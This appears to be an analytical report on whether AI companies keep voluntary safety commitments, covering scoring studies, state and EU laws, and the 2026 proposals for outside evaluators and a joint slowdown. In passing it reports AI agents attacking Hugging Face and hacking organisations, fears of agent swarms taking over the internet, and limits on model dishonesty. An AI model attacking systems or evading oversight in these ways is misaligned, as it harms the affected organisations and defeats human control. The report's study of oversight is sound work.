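Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. Roughly half the final scores were 1s, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was about halfway between that level and perfect agreement. They attributed the disagreements largely to the vague wording of the commitments. All four researchers then settled the disputed scores through discussion.

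The average company scored 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. The worst results were on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Those averages count the data company Palantir as one of the zeros, but it has full marks on the detailed score sheet. With that score, the average on weights rises to 23% and the overall average to 53%.

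### Why disclosure is not compliance

A score of 0 meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, so a company could keep a promise and still score 0, as Wang and colleagues note. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. This limitation matters most for security, because revealing exactly how a company guards its model weights would help thieves. The 17% reflects how little companies disclosed about security, and their actual security could have been much better or worse.

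Scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they didn't make models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research, although it disbanded its Superalignment team during the period covered. Its promise to give the team 20% of its computing power wasn't one of the White House commitments, so breaking it couldn't lower OpenAI's score.

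The study's public reporting score is its best guide to whether companies kept their promises, because a company that fails to report has broken that commitment. Anthropic scored 100%, Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia scored 86%, and OpenAI, Cohere, Meta and Microsoft scored 71%. OpenAI lost points for not adequately reporting its main model's limitations or suitable uses. Even these scores can quickly become outdated. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report less than three months after the study's cut-off date.

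### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers more recent conduct. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they chose. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

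Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

The index measures safety practices in general, and promises are only a small part of it. Anthropic had scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) the previous summer, so its score hardly changed in the year it withdrew its promise to pause. The comparison is rough because the indicators changed a little between editions. One reviewer wrote that the withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic still got the highest grade of any company for its safety framework. A company can therefore get a high grade for a detailed framework and lose little for weakening the main promise in it.

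The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose reviewers with no conflicts of interest. That may be true of their finances, but people who think the whole industry is reckless will probably grade it harshly. This should lower all the scores more than it changes their order.

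Two of the index's indicators could change the companies' ranking. One gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey, and the other for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add the safety controls they need.

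The five companies that answered the survey are also the five with the highest scores. If answering were unrelated to a company's score, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies with more to report may be more willing to answer, but answering also earns credit and gives the reviewers more evidence. xAI skipped the survey this time and fell from fourth place to seventh, but the reviewers had other reasons to lower its score, including reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

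### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 allow a cleaner comparison, because every signatory promised the same thing by the same date. Sixteen companies told the British and South Korean governments that they would publish a framework for managing severe risks before a summit in Paris in February 2025, and four more companies joined later. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets a company change its approach if it publicly explains why, so an openly explained change doesn't break the promise.

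METR, the nonprofit that helped develop the idea of such frameworks, keeps a list of them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 signatories. The other six signatories were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM had summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had published a framework for its on-device AI. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Keeping the promise would have required little more than writing a document, and these two companies broke it under any interpretation.

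METR's list shows only whether a framework exists, and METR says listing one is not an endorsement. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also graded the contents. It found that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise by the deadline. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group describes its method as public advocacy and has run campaigns against particular AI companies, so it benefits from finding violations.

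The Midas Project now also tracks whether companies follow their published frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases from the project's records.

- About a week after xAI published its 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK benchmark, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.
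- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for hacking. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against the model itself pursuing bad goals. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, which it had no robust way to measure.
- The same month Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after a material improvement, but Google at first pointed to its evaluations of the older model. It later said it had run additional ones.

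The xAI case looks like a broken promise. The OpenAI case depends on how you read the framework, though the Midas Project reasonably argues that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release (Fortune, 2026). The Google case is the least certain. The group suspects Deep Think was already running on an unannounced model, because Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. Google said it was running on Gemini 3 Pro.

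Musk, Altman and Hassabis have very different reputations, yet a critic can accuse all three of their companies of stretching their own rules to release a model. That fits the view that commercial pressure matters more than character. But the Midas Project looks for violations and doesn't count the releases in which a company followed its rules. Without that count, we can't tell whether, for example, xAI breaks its rules in half of its releases and Google in one out of 20.

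### Whether the scores match leaders' reputations

The table shows the companies in the 2026 index that had signed at least one of the two sets of commitments.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Framework promised at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 | Published |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 | Published |
| Google | 77% | 2.01 | Published |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 | Published |
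| Z.ai | Did not sign | 0.88 | None by June 2026 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 0.65 | Draft in February 2025, full version in August |
| Mistral | Did not sign | 0.33 | None by June 2026 |

OpenAI's first place in the White House study is some evidence against the view that trustworthy leaders produce companies that keep their promises. By the end of 2024, when the study's evidence ends, OpenAI's directors had dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, and Leike had complained publicly about how the company treated safety.

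However, OpenAI led Anthropic by only one indicator, 25 to 24, and the two scorers had initially disagreed about an average of seven indicators per company. Three of the six indicators Anthropic missed belonged to a single commitment, which covered research on society's greatest challenges, education, and public understanding of AI. Without that commitment, Anthropic would lead 24 to 23 out of 27 indicators. The ranking changes too easily to support conclusions about Altman and Amodei.

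Size explains much more of the variation. The six highest scorers were all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models. They averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. On the published scores, membership accounts for about three-quarters of the variation between companies. Membership itself earned most of them a point for sharing information about risks, but one point out of 30 can't explain a gap of 33 percentage points. The members are mostly very large companies, and all of them can afford staff to write policies and publish reports.

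Companies that signed in July 2023 also did better, averaging 69% against 45% for those that signed in September. But six of the seven July signatories were also members of the forum, so the effects of signing early and of membership are hard to separate. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 37%. This suggests signing early didn't help much by itself, although one company is weak evidence.

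Disclosure strongly affects these scores, as Apple's 13% shows. Apple is famously secretive and had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off, so its score is weak evidence that Tim Cook, then its chief executive, was the least trustworthy of the 16 leaders.

The AI Safety Index fits the leaders' reputations somewhat better, with Anthropic first and xAI near the bottom. But its reviewers graded the companies in June 2026, after The New Yorker's investigation of Altman and the trial of Musk's lawsuit, and they could weigh the evidence as they saw fit. A reviewer who distrusted Altman might have read ambiguous evidence about OpenAI less charitably. The scores would then match the reputations even if the companies had behaved equally well.

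### How much 16 companies can show

Nobody has published an independent rating of these leaders' trustworthiness. Suppose somebody did, and calculated the correlation r between the ratings and the scores of n companies. The usual test computes

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and calls the result significant if a value that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time when the two are unrelated. With 16 companies, the correlation has to exceed about 0.50 to pass. It has to exceed about 0.67 with the nine companies in the latest index, and about 0.75 with the seven in the summer 2025 edition. For the four companies in the table that have both scores, the threshold is 0.95.

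Those thresholds are very high for this subject, since Mischel rarely found correlations above about 0.30 between personality and behaviour. If the true correlation between a leader's trustworthiness and a company's score were 0.30, a study of 16 companies would detect it only about 20% of the time, and a study of seven about 10% of the time. A study would need about 85 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

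So if someone found no significant correlation in the existing data, we would learn almost nothing. And with 16 companies, only a correlation above 0.50 would be statistically significant, so if the true correlation were 0.30, any significant positive result would overstate it by at least two-thirds.

The 480 scores in the White House study don't solve this problem, because they amount to only 16 observations for a question about leaders.

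### A better study

In a better study, raters with no stake in any of the companies would score each leader's competence, goodwill and integrity separately, using a file that contained only what was on record when the company made its promise. The researchers would publish the scores before any of the promises came due. They could also survey employees anonymously about whether management's actions match its words, a question that proved informative in research on other industries.

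The researchers would also have to list every promise when the company made it. Otherwise they would mostly find promises that became well known because they were broken. Different people, who hadn't seen the ratings, would later record each promise as kept, amended, broken or impossible to verify. Without the last category, a secretive company could look like a dishonest one. Companies would have to let an auditor see some private records to keep that category small.

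Researchers should compare promises that cost about the same to keep. In the inequality K < P + W, a leader keeps a promise if its cost, K, is less than the outside penalty for breaking it, P, plus the weight the leader puts on their word, W. Suppose P is 2, and W is 5 for an honest leader and 0 for a dishonest one. Both leaders keep promises that cost less than 2 and break those that cost more than 7, so they behave differently only when the cost is in between. Publishing a framework is probably too easy to reveal much about integrity, and giving up a fifth of a company's computing power may be too expensive. Delaying a major model by a few weeks seems about right, and researchers could estimate the cost from the revenue and the lead over competitors that the company stood to lose.

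Comparing a company's record before and after a change of leader would help to separate the leader's effect from the company's. In an invented example, a company keeps eight out of ten promises before its chief executive leaves and five out of ten afterwards, while similar companies that keep their leaders go from seven to six. The first company's record falls by two more than the others', and the change of leader might account for that difference. Researchers could try this comparison at Google DeepMind, where Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily management from Hassabis in August 2026. A single change proves little, especially as Google still owns the laboratory. The best cases would be departures unrelated to the company's direction, such as those caused by illness.

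The AI industry doesn't have 85 comparable companies, since only 20 signed the Seoul commitments. Researchers could track many promises by each company, some more burdensome than others, and test whether companies with highly rated leaders keep more of the moderately burdensome ones. They could also include drug makers, chemical companies and others that make voluntary safety promises. That would enlarge the sample, but those companies face different pressures and much stricter laws. The ratings would cost the least to collect, but researchers would have to collect them now, because knowing how the companies later behaved could distort them.

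## Laws, outside checks and the joint slowdown proposed in 2026

A law binds a company whoever runs it, so anyone relying on a legally binding promise doesn't have to judge the current chief executive or predict what the next one will do. SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and the AI Act in the European Union now give some safety commitments legal force. In September 2026 the heads of four leading developers said the industry needed a common pace, which none of these laws sets.

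### What the three laws require

California's governor signed SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature lists a company's failure to comply with its own framework among the violations. So if a company's framework calls for testing every new model and the company skips a test, the state can fine it.

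The law also forbids these companies from misstating whether they are following their frameworks, though PolicyRisk notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule addresses the main danger from a dishonest leader, who might quietly break a promise and tell the public that nothing had changed.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final RAISE Act dropped that ban and closely follows California's SB 53, but it requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 usually allows 15 days.

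The AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to test those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice agree to write a framework, follow it, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Act itself doesn't mention company frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

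| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Company's own framework | Must publish and follow it | Must publish and follow it | Must follow it if the company signed the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
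| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Whistleblowers | Can sue over retaliation | No new protection | General EU whistleblower law applies |
| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1 million every eight minutes. If a six-week model delay cost it even 1% of its revenue for those weeks, it would lose nearly $80 million. In the inequality K < P + W, a $1 million fine therefore adds almost nothing to P, the penalty for dropping a promise, unless a court counts many violations. At that rate of revenue, the European maximum would be about $2 billion a year, which a chief executive would have to take seriously.

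According to a second analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies keep their risk assessments of internally used models from the public, though the state still receives summaries.

Employees did keep the right to sue a company that retaliates against them, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains. This right matters because outsiders can rarely see whether a company is following its framework. But the law mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage serious risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test might not qualify.

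There has been little enforcement to learn from. New York's law isn't in force yet, and the European Commission gained the power to issue fines only four months ago. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack isn't a clear example of SB 53 enforcement, because the caption of the state Department of Justice's complaint cites only older laws.

### A framework the company can rewrite

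SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time if it publishes the change and a short reason within 30 days. Suppose a company promises in its framework to give outside testers four weeks with each new model. On 1 June it cuts this to one week, on 10 June it releases a model that testers had for a week, and on 25 June it publishes the change. This appears to be lawful, but this report counts it as a broken promise because the public was still relying on the four-week commitment when the company released the model.

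A legislature could close this gap fairly easily by requiring companies to announce a change before acting on it, or to keep following the framework in force when a model's training began until that model is released. OpenAI's agreement with California already works somewhat like this, since the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain changes.

Stopping companies from promising less is harder. Once a state can fine a company for breaking its framework, voluntary promises in it become riskier to make, and the company's lawyers have a reason to leave out the ambitious ones. OpenAI left its rule on halting development out of the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53. Anthropic removed its promise to pause less than eight weeks after the law took effect, though it gave other reasons and there is no evidence that the law caused the change.

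European law is less exposed to this problem. A company that weakened its framework or left the code of practice would still be legally required to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission could find the company's new rules inadequate.

The state laws may not last, either. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

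### The call to slow down

Employees of the AI companies asked for a way to slow down before their chief executives asked for one. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 of them signed in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They included senior staff such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.

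In early September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned in a post on X that called for a pause. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he warned of human extinction and said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded with a personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Anthropic itself responded that it had been calling for regulation for several years, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

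On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that he feared a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

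His plan had three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

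Anthropic promised to take only the first step alone. Amodei wrote that the second needed industry-wide coordination, and in some cases the government's help, because parts of it would be "legally challenging". Competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel under antitrust law.

The other three leaders replied within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Musk's reply, "Dario is right", and Altman's, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through". Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so news reports overstated the agreement when they described it as four companies endorsing a possible pause.

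| Company | What it promised to do itself | What it wanted from others | What it had done by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Give outside evaluators employee-like access | Industry-wide and international limits on pace | Evaluators had begun work; it had delayed its next model by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Follow Anthropic on evaluators; stay private during 2026 | A federal framework of safety standards | It had backed a House bill requiring embedded evaluators |
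| Google DeepMind | Nothing specific | A standards body led by the United States | It had joined talks about such a body |
| xAI | Nothing specific | Testing of each company's models by its rivals, including Chinese ones | It had signed the White House accord described below |

Altman's position had the fewest conditions. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. But neither he nor anyone else put a number on the slowdown, which makes a promise to "pace the frontier" almost impossible to break.

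Hassabis had proposed his standards body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and fines those who break them. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, and that those talks had begun before the September alarm. American law requires most brokers to belong to the authority, so expulsion can end their business, but an AI company that disliked its test results could leave a purely voluntary body.

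Two weeks later, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a much weaker agreement, a one-page White House accord with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light. The accord sets out four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluation and supervision by an independent board. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can sue over it. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

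### Whether Anthropic would slow down alone

Anthropic had to be more careful when describing its plans to investors. According to Mowshowitz, it said in its October filing that it would accept embedded evaluators but would not pace the frontier on its own, because the rest of the plan would only be useful if it covered the whole industry. In the filing, Anthropic also treated recursive self-improvement as central to its business and warned that it would lose to its rivals without it. Amodei had just said that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

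The two positions are consistent if Anthropic wants a limit that applies to everyone and expects to race until there is one. For a forecaster, the filing is probably the better guide, since a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. But lawyers write such filings cautiously and may have avoided promising any restraint that shareholders could later complain about.

A month later Anthropic did more alone than the filing suggested. Lotz reports that Amodei, besides announcing the six-week delay, said Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is short, and Anthropic calls the rule experimental, so the company can presumably end it. But the rule sets a specific number of days, so the outside evaluators could check whether Anthropic follows it.

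In the same essay, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the broadest promise any of these leaders made that autumn and the hardest to test, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

### Why the companies were not trusted

Critics pointed out that a slowdown could suit the company proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares. If every company slowed down, Anthropic might keep its lead. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere but that the proposals would still be good for his business.

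David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that shut out competitors. This is a reasonable but one-sided test of sincerity, because a leader would fail it if they sincerely thought that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to someone more reckless. Anthropic's six-week delay at least partly meets the challenge.

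Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction drew attention away from harms that already exist, such as the military use of AI to kill people.

Anthropic's critics got better evidence in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been quietly showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that OpenAI supports, and argues that it might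 make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are now.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft bill set out proposals the company had been making for months and left out some things it wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulating a bill shows what it would settle for. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic agreed to revise the draft. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his new proposals still met a "chilly reception"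 outside the company.

The episode bears on Amodei's trustworthiness more directly than the suspicions about his motives. He publicly asked for strong outside limits while his company privately offered Congress weak ones. Cimino's explanation accounts for the missing ideas on pacing, but not for the decision to override state laws.

### Evaluators with ties to the companies

An agreement to slow down needs evaluators whom every company trusts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by slowing down, a company loses 2 units if its rival does the same and 10 if the rival secretly carries on. Its expected loss is 2.8 units if it is 90% sure that evaluators would keep the rival honest, and 6 if it is only 50% sure. A company willing to lose up to 4 units would join in the first case and refuse in the second, even though it is equally worried about AI in both.

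Amodei suggested METR as a possible evaluator. Olson reports that industry sceptics listed many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, and considered them disqualifying. Karnofsky, who worked with METR to develop the idea behind the RSP, now works at Anthropic. But METR also has a link to OpenAI, because it began inside a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

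The whole field has this difficulty. Many evaluators used to work at OpenAI or Anthropic, because few other people know how to test frontier models, and their organisations often accept free use of the models they study. Anthropic's draft bill would have let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That rule is not enough by itself, since a company could still choose a more lenient evaluator next time. A government agency could prevent this by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a common fund.

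Evaluators inside a company also need protection if they report something it wants kept quiet. They would have badges and laptops like employees but work for someone else, and California dropped contractors from SB 53's whistleblower rules. Unless their contracts protect them, they may not have an employee's right to sue.

### Which checks have changed a decision

Staff pressure has the longest record, but its results have been mixed. Coxon's resignation came days before Amodei's essay and probably affected its timing. But Amodei's two stated reasons were about the technology, and he took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' July statement, so people who stayed may have influenced him at least as much as Coxon's resignation did. At Google, staff protests ended the company's work on Project Maven in 2018 but didn't stop the Pentagon contract in 2026.

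OpenAI's response to departures has also been modest. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other organisations, so warnings from employees who stayed hadn't worked either.

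In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told safety-minded staff to quit. Amodei's experience is some evidence that this could work. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. If companies compete for such people, losing them should hurt the companies. But if the most worried employees leave one at a time, each departure makes the next internal protest smaller and removes someone who could report a broken promise.

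Outside evaluators have influenced decisions mostly by establishing facts. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei relied on its account to explain why he had changed his mind about slowing down. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have only just started, and Amodei presented the six-week delay as the company's own choice. These evaluators may be most useful in deciding what the public learns. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that, in Anthropic's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

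Evaluators can't make a company act on what they find. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that companies must also be required to fix the problems, or the evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise". She said outside assessment had shown its limits many times in finance and aviation.

Legal penalties have so far changed what companies publish more clearly than what they build. OpenAI wrote a new framework because of California's SB 53 and the European code, and xAI can't abandon its framework while the California law stands. No company is known to have delayed a release for fear of a $1 million fine. State officials got more from OpenAI in 2025, when the company wanted their agreement before it restructured, than they are likely to get from any company afterwards with a fine of that size.

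The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators some legal backing by requiring developers to let them in. To become law, it would need either the support of a president who has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.
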